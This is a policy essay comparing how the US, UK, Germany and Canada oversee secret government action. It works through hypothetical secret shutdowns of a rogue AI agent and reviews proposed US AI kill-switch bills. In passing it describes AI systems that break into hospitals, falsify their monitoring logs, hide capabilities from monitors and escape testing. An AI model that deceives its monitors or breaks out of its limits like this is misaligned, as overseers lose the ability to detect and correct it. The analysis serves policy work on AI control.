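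Defenders of notice to Congress make a good point that legislators are better placed than judges to assess whether an operation is wise. A judge decides whether an application meets the statute. He is in no position to assess whether sabotaging a Chinese cluster would start a war, and he might be reluctant to overrule a president who says that thousands of people will die that night. Legislators can ask whether a lawful plan is unwise, propose another one, and cut funding for a multi-year program. They can also review many operations together, while a judge sees one application at a time. However, a judge can stop an operation planned for the same night, which legislators cannot do.

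Court approval can also be combined with notice to legislators. Since 2024, certain members of Congress and their staff have had access to the FISC's proceedings, although their attendance has been limited, according to staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. A similar rule for AI cases could let legislators hear a judge question the officials who want a shutdown.

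Courts also have less power over action abroad. An American warrant gives no authority to enter a data center in Singapore, and presidents would insist that judges have no say over covert action there. But an American judge could review domestic orders, and the covert action law requires no notice to Congress for most of those.

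## How the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada oversee secret executive action

British, German and Canadian ministers need an independent judge or commissioner to approve much of their secret surveillance. None of the three countries has a general rule that ministers must tell legislators about a covert operation before it starts. The approval rules were written mainly for spying, so sabotaging a computer can be easier to authorize than reading its contents.

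### What British ministers can sign

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a warrant to intercept messages or hack a device for information, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant without this approval, and the commissioner then has until the end of the third working day after it was issued to decide. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected.

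Destroying something abroad usually falls under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets the foreign secretary authorize acts overseas that would otherwise break British law. The authorization lasts up to six months, and no commissioner has to approve it, though the commissioners' office can inspect it later. An officer in Britain working for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would normally need a judge's approval to copy a foreign laboratory's model weights, but might need only the foreign secretary's authorization to wipe them.

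Ministers can also give companies orders that the public may never see.

| Power | Who gives the order | Outside approval | Does Parliament have to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security notice or technical capability notice (2016 Act) | A secretary of state | A judicial commissioner, in advance | No |
| Direction to a telecoms company about a risky supplier (Communications Act 2003) | The technology secretary | None | Yes, unless the minister thinks this would harm national security |
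| Order blocking or undoing a business deal (National Security and Investment Act 2021) | A Cabinet Office minister | None | No, but the minister publishes a notice and can leave out sensitive parts |
| Emergency regulations (Civil Contingencies Act 2004) | The government | None | Yes. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve |

A national security notice looks the most useful in an AI emergency. It can require a telecoms operator to help deal with an emergency, and the operator has to keep the notice secret. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include many online services. In November 2025 the government introduced a cybersecurity bill that would let the technology secretary direct regulated companies, including large data centers, to act against threats to national security.

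The national security exception in the second row resembles one in an older law, section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984. Ministers used section 94 for more than a decade to obtain phone and internet records in bulk for the intelligence agencies, and did not admit it to Parliament until November 2015.

A company can still challenge a secret order. In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a technical capability notice demanding access to customers' encrypted backups. After newspapers learned of the notice, Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British customers and challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the bare details of the case secret.

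### A committee that depends on the government it oversees

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. By law, the committee can examine an operation that is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister agrees that it meets both conditions. Otherwise, it can examine an operation only if the prime minister asks it to or officials volunteer the information.

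Ministers can refuse to give the Intelligence and Security Committee sensitive material, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports or delay their publication. Boris Johnson received the committee's report on Russian interference in October 2019 but did not clear it for publication before that December's election. It came out in July 2020.

The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists seven organizations under its oversight. The committee's website now lists an eighth, the National Cyber Force, which carries out British offensive cyber operations.

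The committee's independence is in more doubt, because the Cabinet Office controls its staff and budget even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. In May 2025 the committee's Labour chairman, Lord Beamish, publicly accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards for its independence, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*. Beamish was asking for money and so had reason to exaggerate, but his Conservative predecessor, Julian Lewis, supported his account. Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, told Parliament that the committee had been particularly concerned about the Cabinet Office's dominance in his time too. By December 2025 the government had agreed to a temporary increase in the committee's staff, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025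 Press Notice* (2025).

### The Afghan superinjunction

In February 2022 someone at the Ministry of Defence accidentally sent out a spreadsheet with the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook. It asked the High Court for an injunction, but the judge went further and granted a superinjunction, which also banned people from revealing that the order existed. The government then set up a secret resettlement route for Afghans at risk, as Defence Secretary John Healey later told Parliament in his *Oral Statement on Afghan data breach*.

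Healey and the Speaker of the House of Commons knew about the Afghan data leak and were themselves bound by the super injunction, according to PoliticsHome's *Defence Secretary "Deeply Uncomfortable" With Super Injunction Over Afghan Data Leak*. They were in much the same position as the Gang of Eight. Parliamentary privilege would probably have protected them if they had spoken in the House, but the Taliban might then have started looking for the leaked list.

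The Independent's *Intelligence committee demands to know why ministers kept them in the dark* reports that the ISC learned of the leak only when the court lifted the order on July 15, 2025. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had met the committee the day before. In *Intelligence and Security Committee*, the minister Oppong-Asare (2025) described that meeting as an opportunity to "reset the relationship."

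That week the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) used its statutory powers to demand the intelligence assessments behind the secrecy. Those assessments most needed an outside check. Mr Justice Chamberlain had decided to lift the superinjunction in May 2024, but the Court of Appeal overruled him. The order ended after Paul Rimmer, a retired defense intelligence official, conducted a review for the ministry and concluded that the leaked list probably added little to the risk these Afghans already faced. The committee oversees Defence Intelligence and could have asked for such a review much earlier.

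In July 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting heaven and earth* (2026) examined the affair. According to Pajhwok's *UK defence committee blames MoD for leak of 25000 Afghans data* (2026), the report found that the order had prevented Parliament and the media from scrutinizing the government properly, and that the unit responsible for relocating Afghans had recorded 18 more personal data breaches in the 21 months after the leak.

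The government had a good reason for secrecy at first, because publicity could have got people killed. But a judge's involvement did not make up for the lack of oversight by legislators, because the court was asked whether the press could report the leak, not whether the resettlement plan was sensible or worth the money.

### Germany's three overseers and the American search terms

Germany has divided oversight among three main bodies. One is the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, made up of members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The government must inform the panel about the intelligence services' general activities and events of particular importance. The panel can read files and question staff, but it has no general power to stop an operation. Its members can comment publicly on a particular event if two-thirds of those present agree.

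The G10 Commission, named after the article of the constitution that protects private communications, decides whether the services may monitor people's calls and messages in Germany. In an emergency, the ministry can start monitoring before the commission decides, but it must stop if the commission refuses. The third body, the Independent Control Council, began work in 2022 and checks the foreign surveillance of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The council's judges, who come from the highest federal courts, approve the more intrusive measures in advance. In urgent cases, one judge can decide provisionally.

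In one important case, the two older bodies failed as a check on the BND. For years the BND searched the communications it intercepted at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, using terms that the NSA had supplied. Some of the terms targeted European governments and companies. BND staff had noticed this, but the panel learned the extent of it only in 2015. A parliamentary inquiry asked for the list of terms. The government refused because the United States had not agreed, and let a retired judge of its own choosing read the list instead. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal and rejected the G10 Commission's own case to see the list, ruling that the commission was not entitled to sue.

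An AI emergency could raise the same problem. If the NSA warned the BND about a runaway model, German legislators might not be allowed to see the evidence.

The Constitutional Court changed its position on part of this in May 2020, in a case brought by journalists and Reporters Without Borders. The Bundesregierung's *Fragen und Antworten zur BNDG-Novelle* (2020), a government explanation, notes that the court for the first time applied certain basic rights to foreigners abroad in this kind of surveillance. The judges also required an independent body to check whether the surveillance was lawful, and said that promises to foreign intelligence services must not keep information from that body. The ruling gave the government until the end of 2021 to comply and led to the creation of the Control Council.

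The new Control Council left gaps in oversight, and *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf* (Wetzling, 2024) argued that it needed reform after only two years. Having several overseers also gave the BND an excuse to withhold information from one of them. The data protection commissioner asked to see the orders behind some of the BND's hacking abroad. The BND refused, partly on the grounds that only the Control Council could review their legality, so the commissioner had to go to court.

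### The German reform of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the Bundestag voted 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions, to let the intelligence services act against threats as well as report them (Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026)). According to Hausding's *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026), Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, gave shutting down the servers of state-backed hackers as an example of such action.

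The domestic service, the BfV, will get similar powers. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), it will be able to block or divert data during a cyberattack and to delete or falsify data stored to carry out a threat. A government lawyer could argue that this covers corrupting the weights of an attacking AI agent on a server in Frankfurt.

In return, the Control Council takes over the G10 Commission's work and much of the other supervision. Its power to stop sabotage is less clear. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*, which describes the bill that the cabinet approved in August, first reports that the BND needs the council's approval to disable state-linked hackers' infrastructure, but later that the council reviews active measures after they are taken. Both may be true if planned sabotage needs approval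 but the BND can respond to an immediate danger without waiting for it.

Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior official, criticized the July draft at the request of a civil liberties group. Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, found several clauses that would matter for AI:

- The BND's president would order the new operational measures, and only against a foreign power. A runaway agent with no state behind it would not qualify, though the BND could use a separate power against imminent cyber threats.
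- An automated system could decide by itself that a cyberattack was under way and respond by deleting or diverting data. No overseer could approve that beforehand.
- The Control Council would supervise only the handling of personal data. A data center's cooling system contains none.
- The data protection commissioner would lose her role, and with it the oversight system would lose technical expertise.

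The July draft would also create a new kind of emergency for when war or a state of tension seems imminent. The government could declare it with the consent of a simple majority of the oversight panel, without publishing the declaration. Some legal protections would then fall away, and the services could require companies to help them. Schantz thinks this has no basis in the constitution. A declared state of tension needs a two-thirds vote of the Bundestag, whereas the governing parties could approve the new emergency alone, in a closed meeting. The draft would still let legislators refuse consent to a secret emergency, a power that American law does not give Congress.

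The coalition amended the bill again before the vote. Leisegang and Biselli (2026) found in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* that the changes slightly strengthened oversight. They expect little effect from a new advance check on the BND's power to enter private homes. Experts expect the whole reform to reach the Constitutional Court.

### Canada's commissioner, and the operations he does not approve

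Canada divides oversight the most clearly. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, decides in advance whether certain ministerial authorizations are reasonable. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), whose members are appointed experts, examines any department's security work afterwards. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) examines broader questions of policy and performance.

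The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency, needs the defense minister's authorization to collect foreign intelligence in a way that might break Canadian law or intrude on Canadians' privacy. The authorization takes effect only if the Intelligence Commissioner approves it. If waiting for approval would defeat the purpose, the minister can issue an emergency authorization without it, for no more than five days. The minister must notify both the Commissioner and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) of the emergency authorization.

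Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) needs the defense minister's authorization to disrupt a foreign computer network, but not the Intelligence Commissioner's approval. The foreign minister must request or agree to an "active" (offensive) operation, but need only be consulted about a "defensive" one. An authorization can last up to a year and cover a class of activities. CSE may not direct these operations at Canadians or at anyone in Canada, or cause death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence.

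In its first review of CSE's cyber operations, NSIRA found that the agency's applications did not give ministers enough detail to understand the scope of what they were approving, and it recommended more precise descriptions. The foreign minister's consent is therefore a weaker check than it appears, since two ministers can sign the same vague document. American legislators would have the same difficulty with a finding about "hostile or uncontrolled AI." Unlike legislators in a restricted briefing, however, NSIRA could compare the applications with CSE's own records.

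The domestic service, CSIS, faces a stricter rule. It can take measures to reduce a threat, such as disrupting communications or damaging equipment, but it first needs a warrant from a Federal Court judge if a measure would otherwise be illegal or would limit someone's constitutional rights. Canada therefore already has a court that could approve secretly disabling an AI agent on a server in Toronto. Judges have had little practice with these warrants, because CSIS sought none for years after gaining the power in 2015.

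Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) resembles Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister recommends its members and can have passages removed from its reports before Parliament sees them. Ministers can withhold some information about operations and can block a review of an operation that is still under way.

### Secret orders under Canada's Emergencies Act

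Canada's Emergencies Act goes further than any of these arrangements. The government must declare an emergency publicly but can keep individual orders secret. It must give each secret order to a special committee of both chambers within two days. The committee, which meets in private and includes opposition members, can revoke or change the order within 30 days.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau used the Act for the first time in February 2022, against truck drivers who had blocked downtown Ottawa and several border crossings. The government published its orders, including one that made banks freeze accounts, so the episode did not test the rule on secret orders. Trudeau ended the emergency after nine days, and the committee did not meet until March, so it could not have reviewed a secret order during the emergency. If the committee does not yet exist, the two days start only when Parliament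 sets it up.

The Act also requires a public inquiry after every emergency. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led this inquiry, reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal standard. In 2024 a Federal Court judge ruled that it had not. The government refused to give Rouleau its legal opinion, much as American administrations have refused to release opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel.

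Canada's Bill C-8, which the government introduced in June 2025, would let ministers give telecoms companies confidential security orders outside a declared emergency. The ministers would have to notify NSICOP and NSIRA of these orders. No such duty applies to an "is informed" letter in the United States.

### The four countries compared

| Overseer | Consent or notice? | Before or after? | Technical staff | Power to publish |
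|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | Notice | Normally before | Committee staff, but usually not in restricted briefings | A committee can start a disclosure process that ends in a vote of its chamber |
| US: FISC | Consent, for surveillance | Before, or an application within seven days in an emergency | Staff attorneys, plus outside technical advisers in some cases | The government reviews important opinions for release |
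| UK: ISC | Neither as a rule. It asks for information | Mostly after | A small staff that the Cabinet Office controls | The prime minister can remove passages |
| UK: judicial commissioners | Consent, for surveillance and some orders to companies | Before, or within three working days for urgent warrants | Inspectors and a technology advisory panel | An annual report, which the prime minister can edit |
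| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Notice | Mostly after | Its own staff, who can investigate | Two-thirds can agree to comment on an event |
| Germany: Independent Control Council | Consent, for intrusive surveillance | Before, with a provisional check in urgent cases | Its own staff | Reports mainly to the panel |
| Canada: Intelligence Commissioner | Consent, for some surveillance and cybersecurity work | Before, except for five-day emergencies | A small office | Publishes edited decisions |
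| Canada: NSIRA | Neither as a rule. It reviews files | After | Technical specialists | Publishes edited reviews |
| Canada: NSICOP | Neither as a rule. It reviews policy and activities | Mostly after | A small secretariat | The prime minister can remove passages |

American legislators have the strongest right to hear about a covert action beforehand. If the British or Canadian government sabotaged a foreign data center, its oversight committee would probably learn of it only afterwards, if at all. However, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada are better than the United States at having someone outside the government check the files.

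### What the United States could borrow

The easiest rule to copy is automatic expiry. In Canada, a minister's emergency authorization ends after five days. Congress could apply the same five-day limit to secret orders against American AI companies and let officials extend one only with a judge's approval. Under that limit, the June 2026 order against Anthropic would have lapsed on June 17 unless a judge had extended it. Congress could also copy the notice requirement in Bill C-8, so that the intelligence committees receive every secret order to a company, whichever department issued it.

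An American version of Canada's NSIRA would be useful, but it is hard to decide which branch of government should house it. If Congress put it in the executive branch, a president might fire its members, as Donald Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. If it belonged to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, the president could not fire its staff, but the agencies might resist opening their files. The new body could investigate and report on operations, but it could not approve or forbid them.

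The US Constitution prevents Congress from adopting the strongest Canadian and German checks. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing legislation and presenting it to the president. A congressional committee therefore could not revoke a secret order, as the Canadian committee can. Nor could a law make a secret emergency depend on a committee's consent, as the July draft would in Germany. Only judges or executive officials could hold the power to block operations, and Congress could not elect them the way the German panel elects the judges on the Control Council.

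Parliaments have another remedy that Congress lacks. The House of Commons can remove a government that has hidden something from it, without having to prove a crime. This threat makes late notice of operations less dangerous in Britain and Canada. But the governing party usually has a majority and rarely votes to remove its own government. Starmer's government kept the superinjunction in place for a year after replacing the Conservatives, and its majority was never in danger.

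Congress should not copy the British and Canadian committees themselves. Prime ministers choose the members and edit their reports, but legislators can still question them in the chamber every week. A president would gain the same control over his overseers without facing that questioning. American committees choose their own staff, and the party opposing the president can control the committees, as it will from January 2027.

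## A secret shutdown worked through under three sets of rules

Suppose Ledger, the AI agent that broke into the hospitals and utilities, is running on leased servers in an Ohio data center, with copies on a rented cluster in Singapore. Officials want to disable both sites without telling the public. They could be working under any of these rules:

- Present law requires a finding for Singapore but not for Ohio.
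- Extended finding rules would require a finding, and notice to Congress, for secret action in either place.
- A seven-day court rule would let officials act in Ohio at once, but they would have to reverse the action unless a court approved it within seven days.

Only present law exists. The first nine hours are the same in each run.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | NSA analysts trace the break-ins to both sites, with moderate confidence |
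| 2 | The president's advisers meet in person, in case Ledger is reading their email |
| 4 | The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advises orally that there is no time to get a warrant for Ohio |
| 6 | The president orders the operation |
| 8 | The NSA cuts the Ohio servers off from the network, and the CIA corrupts the copies in Singapore |
| 9 | The firm that runs Ledger notices the outage and suspects a technical fault |

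OLC's advice at hour 4 is legally doubtful. Colgan and colleagues think that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. With a sealed warrant, a judge would know about Ohio from the start, and the firm would normally learn of the warrant within 30 days. The runs assume that officials avoid the judge if they can, because other checks matter most when no judge is involved.

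### Under present law

At hour 6 the president tells the Gang of Eight about Singapore. A legislator might ask whether there are also copies in the United States, but the covert action law does not require officials to bring up Ohio.

| When | Who knows outside the executive branch | Who can stop it | What record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | The Gang of Eight, about Singapore | The president | A written note of the Singapore decision. Ohio needs none |
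| Day 3 | The same eight. Other committee members know only that a restricted finding exists | The president can reconnect Ohio. Nobody can restore the Singapore copies | The signed finding for Singapore |
| Day 30 | Perhaps both committees, about Ohio | The president, or a judge if the firm learns enough to sue | Perhaps a written notice about Ohio |
| Day 180 | All committee members, about Singapore, unless the president renews the limit on access | As on day 30 | His reasons for any renewal |

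By day 30 the committees should have heard about Ohio if the NSA considers its part a significant intelligence activity.

The operation stops Ledger at both sites within eight hours. But because the operation is secret, nobody has told the hospitals to cancel the logins Ledger created, and any copy the NSA missed could still use them.

### If the finding rules also covered domestic action

Congress would have to delete the word "abroad" and add a new purpose that covers protecting American hospitals, since a finding must support foreign policy objectives. The law should also state that a finding gives the president no new power at home, because his lawyers might otherwise read a notice requirement as permission to sabotage American companies.

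Nothing changes for Singapore, so this table covers only Ohio.

| When | Who knows outside the executive branch | Who can stop it | What record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | The Gang of Eight | The president, though any of the eight can urge him to wait | A written note of the decision |
| Day 3 | The same eight. Other members know only that a restricted finding exists | The president | The signed finding, which names the agencies, and his reasons for limiting access |
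| Day 30 | The same, unless he has widened access | The president | The legal basis, if a committee has demanded it |
| Day 180 | All committee members, unless he renews the limit | The president, or Congress by passing a law | His reasons for any renewal |

The main gain is at hour 6, when a legislator can ask why nobody has called a judge. A committee's demand for the legal basis would also push OLC to write down advice it had given only orally. But the president could ignore all eight legislators and go ahead with the shutdown at hour 8.

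### If the action lapsed without a court's approval

This scenario assumes that Congress has given a court a standard for deciding which AI systems are dangerous and has limited provisional action to reversible steps, so the NSA may disconnect the Ohio servers but not wipe them. As with an emergency wiretap, the attorney general informs a judge when the action begins. The firm normally gets a hearing within two days, and each approval lasts up to 90 days.

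| When | Who knows outside the executive branch | Who can stop it | What record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | One judge | The president | A note of the call to the judge |
| Day 3 | The judge, the court's staff and the firm | The judge | A transcript of the hearing and a draft application |
| Day 30 | The same people | The judge or an appeals court | The sworn application and the order from day 7 |
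| Day 180 | The same people | The judge or an appeals court | A renewal from about day 97. The next is due around day 187 |

The judge would probably approve, because the hospitals' own records would back up the NSA's account. The firm might even support the shutdown once it learned that its logs were false.

The court rule does not require anyone to tell legislators about the Ohio shutdown, though the NSA may still have to report it to the committees under its general reporting duty. The judge has no authority over the operation in Singapore, and might approve the Ohio shutdown without knowing that the CIA had destroyed foreign property on the same evidence.

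### A president who invents the threat

Suppose Ledger does not exist. An AI company's founder is financing the president's opponents, and the president wants to ruin the company. A loyal official writes an assessment claiming that the company's newest model has escaped and is breaking into hospitals. The president orders the same operation against the company's servers in Ohio and Singapore. Customers notice the outage immediately, so he can hide only who caused it.

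Under present law, the company's engineers would find signs of an attack and probably call the FBI. They could easily show that their model had not attacked any hospitals, but they wouldn't know anyone had accused it. The Gang of Eight would hear a false story about Singapore and could not phone a hospital to check it. An analyst or lawyer inside the government might refuse to take part or leak the plan. If no one did, the plan could stay secret for years, as President George W. Bush's surveillance program did.

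Under the extended finding rules, four legislators from the other party would learn the company's name before its servers went offline, and they would know whose company it was. They could ask which hospitals Ledger had attacked and demand to see the NSA's original reports. They could not stop the operation, but a speech in Congress would be much more effective here than in the real emergency, because there is no agent to warn. The president would also have signed a false document, which could help a later investigation.

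The court rule would give the company the best chance. An official would have to swear to the story, and by day 2 the company could answer it with its own logs and statements from the hospitals. The judge could order the servers back online on day 3. If the government persuaded the judge to postpone the hearing, he would see only the government's file, and he could be misled like the four judges who approved the surveillance of Carter Page.

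| Rules | Who would most likely expose the invention | Earliest realistic point |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | A government insider, or investigators hired by the company | No fixed point |
| Extended finding rules | A legislator from the other party, with help from cleared staff | Hour 6 for suspicion, days or weeks for proof |
| Seven-day court rule | The company, at its hearing | Day 2 |

A president who invents a threat might also not tell the judge about the shutdown. The authority to keep the servers offline would then run out on day 7 without the company knowing. The officials involved would know, and Congress could make it a crime for them to continue, as it did for surveillance that violates FISA. The president could also do most of the damage in Singapore, where the court rule doesn't apply.

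### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order an AI company to shut down a model, but the company would have to tell its users. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The provisions below come from the text Lieu's office posted, which is dated ten days before the bill's introduction.

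Under the U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. His order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so he could slow a model down instead of stopping it. The company would have to preserve the weights and the model's activity data, which investigators would need if the order turned out to be a mistake.

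On the points that matter most in the runs, the bill provides the following:

| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | The secretary must report the order, the company's name and the finding that led to it. There is no deadline, and the bill names no committee |
| Secrecy | The company must tell users about the order as far as practicable. Nonpublic information that it gives the department is exempt from public records laws |
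| Review by the department | The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If he does not answer within five days, the company loses |
| Review by a court | The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The court has no deadline |
| Expiry | None |

After notice and a hearing, the secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an order. That is about 15 times what a company at the bill's revenue threshold earns from the model in a day.

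The threshold would probably keep the bill from being used against Ledger. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A mid-sized firm would fall well short of that. The developer of the original model might qualify, but in the scenario that Colgan and colleagues describe, it has no control over the adapted agent or the servers. The secretary could widen the definitions by rule, but not in time to act on the night of an emergency.

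The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in such a test with an unreleased OpenAI model.

The president with an invented threat would find a large company an easier target. The secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred," so a forecast is not enough. But only one of the four kinds of incident requires deaths or economic damage. Another is a model hiding "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system, which would be easy to allege and hard to disprove quickly. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the shutdown power.

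The abuse would at least be public. The company would know about the order within minutes and could go to court that day, and its users would know that the government was responsible. A president who wanted secrecy would avoid the Act, and the bill does not make its procedure the only lawful way to shut down an AI system.

Brendan Steinhauser, a supporter who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Bill Gates disagrees with the focus on shutdowns and prefers mandatory monitoring, Giella reports. But Ledger's firm did monitor its agent, and the agent falsified the logs. The government would still depend on the companies' cooperation, as DW objects, but the companies are the ones with access to the controls. According to Axios'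 *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues," which could stop a model before the secretary had signed anything.

### Where the bill stands, and its rivals

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be in a better position to promote it in January, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18.

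Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown mechanism but let the company decide when to use it. That prevents a president from using the switch against a rival, but does nothing about a company that refuses to act. On September 16 Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Republican Senator Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried that a mandate could reach medical software and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected this as another delay. In WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), he said there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI.

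Unlike the Kill Switch Act, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act sets a deadline for notifying Congress. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers would have seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, and the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Congress would learn about the danger but not necessarily about the government's response.

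Other bills deal with what happens before an emergency:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would also bar states from adding new duties in those areas.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer, calls for national standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents.
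- The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator is running, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders.
- A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, Reason (2025) reported.

In mid-September, Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

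### Choices for anyone drafting a law

**Who is told.** Briefing the Gang of Eight before the operation informs leaders of both parties without alerting Ledger. Each of the four committee leaders should be able to bring a cleared engineer, because they might suspect that a threat was invented but be unable to show it without technical help. Once the servers are offline, the full committees should be briefed too. Intelligence officials could reasonably object that a leak about how they traced Ledger would help any surviving copies. They could share the tracing method with a smaller group and still tell the full committees what the target was and what evidence of harm they had.

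Congress could require notice before any step that officials can't reverse, such as deleting model weights, and within 48 hours of any other step. The law might need an exception for an AI agent that is spreading too fast for officials to wait. A fixed deadline would at least make a late report an obvious violation, which the phrase "in a timely fashion" does not.

Officials should attach a two-page technical annex to the finding or the court application. It should state what the system did, which victims confirmed it, who tested the evidence, who disagrees and what else runs on the same machines. In the invented case, officials would have to name a hospital that did not report a break-in. The annex would take time to write, and false precision could make weak evidence look strong. The first version should therefore be short, with a fuller one by day 7, and a technical official who did not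 propose the operation should sign the annex.

Automatic expiry after seven days gives officials time to prepare a case and keeps a temporary order from becoming permanent just because nobody reconsidered it. But the real Ledger could come back online if the judge needs until day 9 to decide. Congress could let the judge grant one short extension to finish the hearing. Expiry works only in combination with the ban on irreversible steps before approval.

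**The company's right of appeal.** In the invented case, only the company has both the evidence and a strong reason to use it. Congress could reverse the Kill Switch Act's rule on silence, so that an order ends if the secretary does not answer the company within five days. But an overwhelmed department might then release a dangerous system by accident. Only a judge should be able to delay the company's hearing. Other tenants of the data center also need a way to appeal.

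**Publication after a fixed time.** The government could publish the fact of a domestic shutdown and its legal basis within 30 days, and most of the evidence within a year. Inventing a threat would be riskier for a president who knew when the evidence would become public. Publishing the Singapore half could cause a diplomatic crisis or expose a method the CIA still needs, so Congress might settle for a full report to the committees. Agencies also miss publication deadlines, as the administration did with the surveillance court's opinion on section 702. Officials who want more time to publish records of domestic action should have to ask a judge before the deadline.

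Congress would also have to make the procedure the only lawful way to shut down an American AI system in secret. Otherwise a president could avoid the court and the deadline by sending a Commerce Department letter. This rule might leave him without a lawful response to an emergency that Congress had not foreseen, and he might claim constitutional authority to ignore the rule, as Bush did with FISA. But the officials he ordered to act would know they were breaking a statute, and some might refuse.
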